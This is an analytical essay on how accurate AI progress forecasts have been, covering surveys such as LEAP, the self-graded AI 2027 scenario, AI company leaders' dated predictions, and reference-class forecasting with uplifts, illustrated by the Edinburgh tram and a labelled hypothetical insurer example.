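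Survey organizers sometimes misdescribe their own questions. LEAP asked experts to predict what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the first version of the LEAP report described as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who expects 23% of the panel to say progress was rapid might put the chance of rapid progress well below 23%, or above it.

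### A scenario that ran ahead of events

"AI 2027", a detailed story about AI overtaking people, is the best-known recent forecast to predict faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, AI takes over all programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. He also said that adding so much detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

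*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own predictions for 2025. It estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, and concludes that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5%, about a fifth of the rise |
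| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| AI makes software research much faster | By the end of the year, about where the story had started |

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. This gave them a lower grade, which is somewhat reassuring because they were grading their own predictions.

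The forecasters' grade for their prediction of METR's time horizons depends heavily on what counts as the prediction. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% when measured against a typical run of the model behind the graph. A critic could fairly use the first figure, because readers saw the original graph, but someone who wants to know how well the model works should use the second.

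The predictions in words were harder to grade. The authors thought most of them were on schedule but admitted that the leading company was ahead by two months at most, not the predicted three to nine. A reader objected that the story had AI companies updating their models "frequently" but didn't specify how often.

A pace of 65% delays the story by only 11 to 18 months. The events of 2027 were due 21 to 33 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their own estimate was between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the calculation assumes that the rest of the story will happen in the same order at a steady pace, and test scores and revenue in 2025 can't show whether AI will take over AI research at all.

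The grade also goes out of date quickly. A co-author, replying to a critic on Second Thoughts, said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story's predictions and that company valuations had largely caught up with them.

Individuals have made bolder predictions and been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Victor Taelin was willing to bet that AGI, defined as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, would arrive by the end of that year, and the evaluation marks this as false. Survey medians have mostly been too low, but many of the predictions that attract attention online were much too high.

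### Which surprises count

All these records depend on who chose the questions. Organisers tend to ask about new tests on which AI scores badly, because a score of 98% leaves little to predict. A score that starts near zero can hardly fall, so almost any change is a rise. People then remember the questions with the most surprising answers. Two other benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest get less attention. AI scored somewhat higher than forecast on one, which tested recognising what happens in videos, and lower than forecast on the other, which tested recognising images altered to fool the system. An early analysis of AI questions on Metaculus also found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress.

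The choice of tasks matters too, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 illustrate. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She checked them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had also proved new theorems, though perhaps not written them up well enough for a top journal, and could probably write a simple interactive story. It clearly could not organise a wedding, and she was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

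Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show this, because her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly, and AI had managed between two and four. Her impression is based more on how far AI was ahead of her predictions in mathematics. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The benchmarks in the surveys above include few of the difficulties of a task like planning a wedding, where caterers may not reply and relatives may change their minds.

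LEAP's early results are also skewed, because forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. If experts expect AI to score 33% by 2030, a higher score in 2026 would show that they guessed too low, but no one can show that they guessed too high until 2030. The early errors will therefore all be in one direction, even if half of the forecasts eventually turn out too high. The experts also predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, which may yet prove too optimistic. Questions that all closed on the same date, such as those in the 2025 survey, are a fairer test, and the errors there were more mixed.

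Finally, there have been fewer independent surprises than reports of them. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and the 2025 survey and LEAP both included questions on FrontierMath. The same improvements in language models also raise scores on many benchmarks.

The specialists gave each of the tournament's four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four were independent, we could multiply those ratios, and the results would favour the specialists' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If they were all signs of one event, the arrival of much better language models, the results would favour it by only about 2 or 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably in between, but 65 to 1 is far too high.

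Sarma and colleagues recommend running frequent tournaments on AI milestones between six and 24 months away. These would produce more outcomes to check forecasts against, but another 20 mathematics and programming tests would mostly repeat the same evidence. Questions about robots, hospital use or the reliability of AI on long, messy jobs would add more, because language models could improve without determining the answers.

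## Judging what AI companies' leaders and employees predict

Forecasters in a tournament all answer the same questions, but the heads of AI companies choose which questions to address, on stage or on social media, and rarely give a probability. The press still quotes them far more than it quotes any panel. Their employees have also made forecasts, mostly in surveys that publish only group results, so a company's share price doesn't depend on one employee's answer. An engineer may expect slower progress than her chief executive announces, so it makes sense to check the two groups' forecasts separately.

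### Eight dated claims

The table lists eight well-known claims with deadlines. Some are famous because they failed, so the share that came true is not a base rate for leaders' predictions in general.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla), December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed by years |
| Geoffrey Hinton (Google and the University of Toronto), 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists "within five years", or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Missed in 2021, except on narrow tasks |
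| Musk, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), November 2024 | The best SWE-bench score will probably rise from 50% to 90% in a year | November 2025 | About 81% by the end of 2025 |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed "any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), February 2025 | An OpenAI model may become the world's best competitive programmer | End of 2025 | Arguably met |
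| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |

Musk's forecasts about cars were the least accurate. In 2015 he told *Fortune* that autonomy was a much easier problem than people thought. He later forecast a million robotaxis in 2020, on the assumption that Tesla's existing cars already had the necessary hardware and that one software update would turn them all into taxis. If the software had worked, adoption could have been very fast. But Tesla only began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car who could stop it. Regulation doesn't explain the wait there, because Texas had legalised cars without drivers in 2017. Ten years of wrong forecasts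 had not made Musk noticeably more cautious. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half of the American population by the end of the year, and it did not.

Tesla's competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, did open driverless taxi rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, using detailed maps and more kinds of sensor than Tesla. So someone who heard Musk in 2015 and concluded that no car would drive itself within a decade would also have been wrong. But driverless cars made only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. LEAP's median expert expects 20% by 2030, according to Murphy and colleagues.

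Musk's claim about "any single human" had a similar history. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In January 2026, at Davos, he said this might happen by the end of that year and would happen no later than 2027. At the end of 2025, AI was better than most people at many things, but exceeding any single person means doing everything that person can do. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in April 2026, no model on METR's chart could complete software tasks four times out of five if they took a skilled person longer than an hour and a half, while programmers regularly finish projects that take weeks.

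In December 2024 Musk also put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". Thirteen months later he said 2030 or 2031. Someone nearly certain of 2030 would need strong evidence that progress was slowing before considering 2031, but AI had improved quickly in those 13 months. He probably meant "~100%" as emphasis, so it would be a mistake to calculate a Brier score from it.

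### Radiologists and programmers

Hinton, whose research helped start the current wave of AI, was an insider in AI but an outsider in medicine. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) would obviously do better than radiologists. He added that it might take ten.

He was forecasting what AI could do and, by implication, what would happen to jobs. The forecast about jobs was badly wrong. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average. Radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and other doctors. Cheaper and faster reading can also lead doctors to order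 more scans. Training takes around five years after medical school, so a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have begun to run short of them in about 2021.

The capability forecast is harder to score. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists using AI found at least as many breast cancers as two radiologists working without it, while doing 44% less reading. Reading mammograms is a narrow task, and people still made the decisions. On a set of 50 difficult cases in 2025, specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best general-purpose AI model 30%. A newer model reached 51% about two months later, so these scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had been speaking only about analysing images,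 though his original statement didn't include that limit.

Amodei's forecast about code is vaguer, because he didn't say whose code he meant when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. If he meant the world's, he was clearly wrong. Google, which has better access to AI than most employers, reported that spring that AI's share of its code was well over 30%. Anthropic has every reason to use its own model, Claude, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, eight months after the latest date he gave.

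In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had already come true within Anthropic. If the company had passed 90%, it would probably have said so instead of saying "over 80%." He may have been counting something else, such as the code on particular teams or short scripts that programmers use once and delete. He had also said in March that AI might be writing "essentially all" code within a year, which did not happen even at Anthropic.

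Still, Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and by May 2026 it was at least 80%. Amodei's forecast of 90% was at most ten percentage points too high by then, while a sceptic who expected the share to stay below 10% would have been at least 70 points too low. Amodei was right about the direction and rough size of the change at his own company, but he expected it too soon.

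### Claims that came close

In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around millionth among the world's competitive programmers, a later one 175th, and an unreleased one about 50th. He said that a model might reach first place by the end of the year. That September, OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. The forecast held up well, except that one contest doesn't establish a world ranking and the students compete in teams of three with one computer. Altman had based it partly on the unreleased model, which outsiders couldn't use.

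Amodei's forecast for SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, was about nine points too high. Scores rose by roughly 31 points instead of the 40 he expected. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey, who answered months later when the record was already 71.7%, missed by about seven points. The test's faulty checks may have capped scores below both forecasts.

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is harder to count as a successful forecast. When Altman announced it in October 2025, he gave a date but no test for whether the goal had been met, and said that the company might "totally fail". In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI declared that it had reached the goal, defining the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on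 the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That doesn't refute the claim, since an intern needs supervision, but another judge could reasonably have required fewer interventions. OpenAI chose the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result itself.

OpenAI also partly controlled the outcome, since it could assign more staff and computing power as the deadline approached. Meeting the goal is therefore better evidence that the company can deliver its own projects than that it can predict progress in the field. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be easier to judge if an outside group published a test for it now.

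### Forecasts about their own business

AI companies also predict how many users they will have. In December 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was aiming for a billion users over the following year. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users then. By February 2026 it had just over 900 million, having achieved about 86% of the planned increase. It passed a billion later that year, months behind the plan.

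Anthropic made a much larger error in the other direction. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year, and that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. This means that revenue would multiply by 80 if it grew at that rate for four quarters. In the first quarter alone it about tripled (the fourth root of 80 is about 3.0), while tenfold growth in a year implies a factor of about 1.8 per quarter. At the end of the quarter, revenue was therefore about 1.7 times what steady growth at the planned rate would have produced, a large gap but much smaller than the eightfold difference between the two annual figures.

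A company may also plan its computing capacity for less growth than it expects. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that arrived a year late. Buying too little only loses some sales, so a company should plan cautiously, and some of Anthropic's apparent error was probably deliberate.

This also helps to explain how Amodei could predict enormous changes in public while spending more carefully. He told Patel that he was less sure about how fast customers would pay for powerful AI than about when it would exist. Readers can learn something by comparing a company's spending with its leaders' public predictions, because a company loses money if it buys on a wrong forecast, but usually loses nothing if a prediction made on stage is wrong.

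### Did the technology or the customers arrive late?

These cases don't give much support to the common defence that AI companies' leaders are right about the technology and wrong only about how fast people adopt it. Two of the forecasts were wrong about capability. Tesla's software couldn't drive without supervision, and that forecast had the longest delay in the table. AI at the end of 2025 couldn't do everything that any one person could. The forecasts about adoption were wrong in both directions, since ChatGPT gained users slightly more slowly than OpenAI planned and Anthropic's sales grew much faster than it had prepared for.

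The defence works best for radiology, where AI became useful for some tasks and hospitals kept hiring. Even there, the systems of 2021 could not do most of a radiologist's work.

The worst misses may have more to do with how absolute the claims were. "Complete autonomy" and "any single human" allow no exceptions, so the system has to handle every rare case. A self-driving car that completes 99.9% of its trips without help would seem almost finished to anyone who rode in it for a week, but a million such cars making ten trips a day each would need help 10,000 times a day. An engineer who has reduced failures from one trip in ten to one in a thousand has made great progress, but may still have the hardest part left. A claim about a benchmark score or the share of code written by AI can come nearly true even if the system still fails on the last few cases.

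Eight claims are far too few to test this, and the most absolute ones about AI and cars all came from one man. Someone could test it by collecting every claim with a date attached that company leaders made in, say, 2026, sorting the claims by how many exceptions they allow, and scoring their accuracy later.

Several important predictions are still unresolved. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The claim about jobs is almost impossible to score without a probability, because he said only that this could happen.

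### What employees predict in a survey

LEAP is the best test so far of whether people who work in the AI industry expect faster progress than other experts. Its first three surveys, in 2025, included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences among the four groups' forecasts.

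They compared every pair of groups on each forecast that clearly implied faster or slower progress. Of the 408 comparisons (six pairs on 68 forecasts), 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess would be mildly surprising if the comparisons were independent, but the same people answered every question, so a few unusual respondents could have affected many results at once. There is little sign here that industry employees are more optimistic than the other groups, or that economists are more sceptical.

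The evidence is weaker for staff at the leading companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected faster progress than everyone else by one standard deviation, and the other 56 resembled the economists, the industry group's average would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the economists'. With groups of this size, a single comparison would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting that difference.

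The industry members had a median of 9,100 academic citations, against 2,200 for the economists, so many were prominent researchers who may think much like professors. LEAP doesn't show what a typical product engineer at OpenAI expects, let alone a salesperson there.

Experts within the same group disagreed a great deal, so an expert's employer doesn't predict her forecast well. A quarter of all the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Across the questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

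The gap between the panel and company leaders was much larger. Murphy and colleagues say that most of LEAP's forecasts fall "far short" of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030. Past trends would imply 6.8%, so the experts did expect something to slow hiring. But when someone wrote in August 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that this was "about right".

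### A share of votes reported as a probability

On average, LEAP's experts expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress by 2030 and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and condenses years of research into days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the error.

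Critics of the original wording pointed out that an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote isn't giving her a 55% chance of winning. The same 23% could come from experts with very different beliefs:

| What the expert believes | Expected vote for "rapid" | Chance that most panelists choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| A 23% chance that everyone does, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
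| A 40% chance that 57.5% do, otherwise nobody | 23% | 40% |

The institute has no objective test for whether progress was "rapid", so it asked about votes, which it can count in 2030 and use to reward accurate forecasts. The method is reasonable, but it doesn't give the probability a reader is likely to want.

A critic also argued that the slow scenario was not slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress. One of the report's authors replied that they only had to choose the closest match, so someone who expected less would choose slow. He also said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. A panelist who expects large advances and one who expects almost none could therefore both choose "slow".

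### AI experts and economists on the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid the experts $100 an hour.

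Karger and colleagues' published comparisons combine the company employees with the policy researchers as "AI experts", so they don't show what the employees alone think. The employees may also not have been typical. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to people in the industry, including some duplicates, and only 30 people completed the survey.

The table gives the average probability of rapid progress, followed by each group's median forecasts for the United States.

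| Forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if progress is rapid | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output in 2050, if progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income in 2050, if progress is rapid | $100,000 | $95,000 |

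The AI experts were barely more likely than the economists to expect rapid progress. The two groups differed mainly in how much they thought it would change the economy. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% growth and in about 13 years at 5.3%. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more, while three quarters of the economists expected 4.5% or less. The AI experts also expected more unemployment and a lower income for the typical household, so their forecasts didn't simply reflect optimism about their own field.

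Economists also disagreed with one another mainly about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts. Nearly 80% came from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario. Disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%. About 98% of the disagreement between economists was therefore about AI's effect on the economy.

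The scenarios may hide some disagreement about the technology. One economist might take "rapid" to mean AI that barely fits the description, and another might imagine something far more capable. Any resulting difference in their forecasts would be counted in the calculation as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, but that probably matters less, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

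If the result is roughly right, knowing more about AI models would do little to settle the argument about growth, so inside knowledge gives an AI company employee little advantage in that argument.

But the economists could also be too cautious. Karger and colleagues displayed past statistics prominently in the survey, and suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to them. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6%. If Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% comes true by then, their forecast will have been much less accurate than his.

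### Why leaders' dates are earlier

Leaders have strong reasons to give early dates. Tesla began selling a "Full Self-Driving" option in 2016, years before its cars could drive without supervision, and each promise that the software was nearly ready made the option easier to sell. AI companies that lose money need investors to believe in large future profits, and recruits too, because they are often paid partly in shares. The companies also want particular policies from governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027, and in the same document it asked for stricter controls on chip exports and a large increase in electricity supply.

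Amodei had given much the same date in public two months earlier, so he was telling officials and the public roughly the same thing. That is some evidence that he believed it, but only weak evidence, because an early date helps with both investors and officials.

There is also a good case for taking the dates leaders predict seriously. Leaders see results months before anyone else, and panels have often underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that by May 2026 the record on METR's chart had nearly reached the level LEAP's experts expected at the end of the year. The experts' estimates of AI's impact by 2040 have also moved toward the leaders' view, though only slightly.

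When progress beats a panel's forecast, leaders who predicted faster progress didn't necessarily know better, because someone who always predicts very fast progress would look well informed too. Altman's programming forecast is more persuasive because he named a measure and a date, and explained how the unreleased model had done. For other forecasts, we could check whether a leader ever correctly predicts less progress than outsiders expect, as someone with real inside knowledge sometimes should.

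Leaders with similar access also disagree widely. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly closer to five. Amodei had said 2026 or 2027, and Musk had said that AI could surpass any single human by the end of 2025. All three could see their own companies' unreleased models, and those companies were competing closely. Their definitions partly differed, but Hassabis's standard of "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" is not obviously harder to meet than Musk's. If unreleased models were the main reason for the early dates, their forecasts should have been much closer.

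## Correcting the forecast

Company heads who give such different dates can't all be right, and anyone planning around one of their dates needs a way to correct it. Governments have had the same problem with builders' forecasts for much longer. Some now use reference-class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a calculation. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how he and the consultancy Cowi developed it for British transport projects.

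To correct a £100 million estimate for a planned road, a forecaster first chooses a class of finished projects large enough for meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new road for a fair comparison. Next, she works out how far each project went over its estimate. Of Flyvbjerg's 172 roads, eight in ten overran by 32% or less. She then places the new road among them. If she has no reason to think it better or worse than the others, a budget of £132 million gives it an 80% chance of staying within budget, and £115 million gives it an even chance. Finally, she adjusts for differences between this road and the class. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition only with evidence that the new road's managers estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues on the earlier roads did.

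The addition is called an uplift. The forecaster doesn't need to know why earlier estimates were too low or what will go wrong with the new road.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of these uplifts was in October 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism. Arup, an engineering firm reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, instead applied the rail uplifts, which were 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these were probably too low, because they came from overruns measured from the decision to build, and this line was still at an earlier stage.

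By 2007 the planned route had changed and ran from the airport to Newhaven on the coast, so the final cost can't be compared with the 2004 figures. The promoter did not use the rail uplifts in 2007, but the second column shows what they would have given.

| £ million | Line 2, 2004 | Airport to Newhaven, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Base cost | 255 | 449 |
| Promoter's estimate | 320 | 498 |
| Base cost plus 40% | 357 | 629 |
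| Base cost plus 57% | 400 | 705 |
| Final cost | – | 776, for a shorter line |

The Edinburgh tram line opened in 2014, three years late, and stopped at York Place in the city centre. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, give the cost as £776 million, 52% over the estimate after inflation. Lord Hardie, who chaired the public inquiry, put it at £835.7 million, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report published today* (2023). He mentioned a landowner's claim that was unknown when the earlier figure came out. Measured against the £776 million figure, a budget of £705 million would still have been too low, but by about £70 million rather than almost £280 million.

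Official guidance put trams among "non-standard" civil engineering projects, with a starting uplift of 66%, but the promoter had classed its tram as standard and started at 44%. The data for standard projects came from three roads. In 2005 the promoter cut the uplift to 24% because it was making progress in managing all 237 risks it had identified. A year later it dropped the uplift and relied on its own risk analysis, in which experts list what could go wrong and guess the probability and cost of each problem, and software then simulates many combinations. By 2007 the promoter had concluded that an allowance of 15% on construction costs was 90% certain to be enough, although past rail projects had required 68% for the same certainty.

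The official guidance wouldn't have helped much by then, because it assumed that a good risk analysis had already removed most of the optimism. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculate that following it in 2007 would have raised the allowance by only £21 million. Flyvbjerg designed the rail uplifts, so he had an interest in showing that the project needed them, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

Much of the overrun came from bad management rather than bad forecasting. The Scottish Government's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report transport secretary statement* quotes Lord Hardie calling the promoter's failures "the principal cause" of the delay and overspending. He also criticised the promoter for not following the guidance on optimism, according to The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures*. But some of the past rail projects used to set the rail uplifts were badly managed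 too, so the uplifts already include a typical amount of mismanagement.

### The Treasury's uplifts

The British Treasury, which has required such corrections since 2003, issued the guidance that the promoter argued its way out of following. It based the corrections on the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which examined 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. On average, projects bought in the traditional way, without private finance, cost 47% more and took 17% longer to build than estimated.

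| Type of project | Starting uplift on cost | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

A team starts with the higher figure and reduces it by showing that it has dealt with the causes of past overruns. For non-standard civil engineering projects, Mott MacDonald attributed 35% of the optimism to inadequate business cases, such as those with unclear requirements. A team that fully solved this problem could cut its uplift from 66% to 43%. Mott MacDonald attributed only 2% of the optimism to procurement, so perfect contracts would cut the uplift by about one percentage point. Edinburgh's promoter had expected its contracts to bring the optimism close to zero.

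The right uplift also depends on how much risk the buyer can accept. In evidence to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2018), Flyvbjerg compared a large uplift to more expensive insurance. A ministry with a hundred projects can give each a budget with an even chance of being enough, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A council building its only tram line may want to be 80% or 90% certain that the budget will be enough.

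*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tested whether reference-class forecasting works, using 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003. They cost 5% more than budgeted on average, compared with 38% for all the projects in Mott MacDonald's review. Park credits the method with the improvement.

That comparison probably makes the method look too good. Mott MacDonald's projects included buildings and equipment, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less. Park also counted only cost increases after a project was fully designed. 68 American projects that did not use the method went over budget by only 8% on average, though their budgets were meant to be more cautious than the British ones.

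Comparing roads with roads is fairer. In Flyvbjerg's older, international data, roads cost 20% more than estimated. If British planners had kept underestimating by that much, and the government had added 15% to every estimate, the average overrun would have been 1.20/1.15 − 1, or about 4%. Park's roads overran by just under 5%. The close match is partly luck, since some of these roads probably had a smaller uplift. Still, it suggests the uplift corrected the average error without making the planners' own estimates any better or worse.

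Of the British projects, 62% finished within budget, while the government had aimed for 50%. With so few projects, chance would produce a figure that high about one time in ten even if the budgets were set correctly, so they may have been about right. The uplift brought the average overrun close to zero, but individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* argues that the method was inaccurate for one large project, the Signalling Programme. One inaccurate forecast is weak evidence against the method, because individual errors can be large even when the average is close to zero.

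Some critics worry that planners will lower their estimates to offset the uplift. Suppose a council would have submitted an estimate of £100 million for a road that will cost £120 million. A 15% uplift raises the official figure to £115 million, and the council might lose its funding. If it submits £87 million instead, the official figure returns to £100 million and the road still overruns by 20%. If the government notices and raises the uplift to 38%, the council can lower its estimate again. To catch this, auditors would need to compare final costs with the estimates before any uplift.

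A larger budget can also cause higher spending. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that contingency money tends to be spent if it is available, and recommended keeping it where a project team can't easily reach it. If contractors spend the whole uplift, the forecast will look accurate even though the project could have cost less, and Park's figures don't show whether this happened.

### An invented AI forecast

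Correcting an AI forecast takes more judgment because there is no set of 172 finished AI projects to draw on. Suppose that in January 2027 an AI company announces a 60% chance that its systems "will handle home-insurance claims from first call to payment" by the end of 2029. An insurer wants to know whether to change its plans for hiring claims staff.

"Will handle" could mean that the systems can do the work in a test, or that insurers use them for it. The company says it means the systems can do the work in a test, but the insurer cares about actual use, which it defines as AI handling at least half of the claims at the country's ten largest insurers. Based on how long these firms took to adopt earlier software, the insurer estimates a 30% chance of such use by the end of 2029 if the capability arrives in time. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

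The 30% has to be the insurer's estimate of wide use if the capability arrives. Its overall estimate of wide use already allows for the technology failing, so multiplying that estimate by 60% would have counted the risk twice.

Next, the insurer checks the 60% itself. An outside panel gives the capability a 15% chance, and extending the trend in test scores gives 40%. Combining different kinds of forecasts usually improves accuracy because some of their errors cancel out. One method is to average their log-odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

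| Source | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Panel | 15% | 0.18 | −1.73 |
| Trend | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Average | 36% | 0.56 | −0.58 |

The average of the log-odds is −0.58, which corresponds to odds of 0.56 and a probability of about 36% (0.56/1.56). A simple average of the three probabilities would be 38%, so the choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters a lot if someone gives an extreme figure. If the panel had said 0.1%, the log-odds average would be 9% and the simple average 33%. The lower figure is reasonable if the panel has very strong evidence, but not if its members wrote 0.1% just to mean "no".

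The weights need not be equal. The insurer might trust the company more if its staff have seen a working system, or trust the panel more if it has a good record on similar questions.

| Weights (company, panel, trend) | Capability | Capability and wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36% | 11% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 42% | 13% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 30% | 9% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 37% | 11% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 26% | 8% |

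With these five sets of weights, the final answer ranges only from 8% to 13%. If the insurer lowered its estimate of the chance of adoption from 30% to 15%, every figure in the last column would halve. The insurer would therefore probably learn more from studying how its own industry adopts software than from deciding exactly how far to trust the company.

The company also predicts that a pilot version will be ready in 12 months. The insurer finds that the company's last few pilots progressed at about 70% of the planned pace. At that pace, 12 months of planned work takes 12/0.7, or about 17 months. A common mistake is to add 30% to the 12 months, which gives only 15.6. The ratio should apply only to work that can slow down. If six of the 12 months were a review of fixed length, the total would be 6/0.7 + 6, or about 14.6 months.

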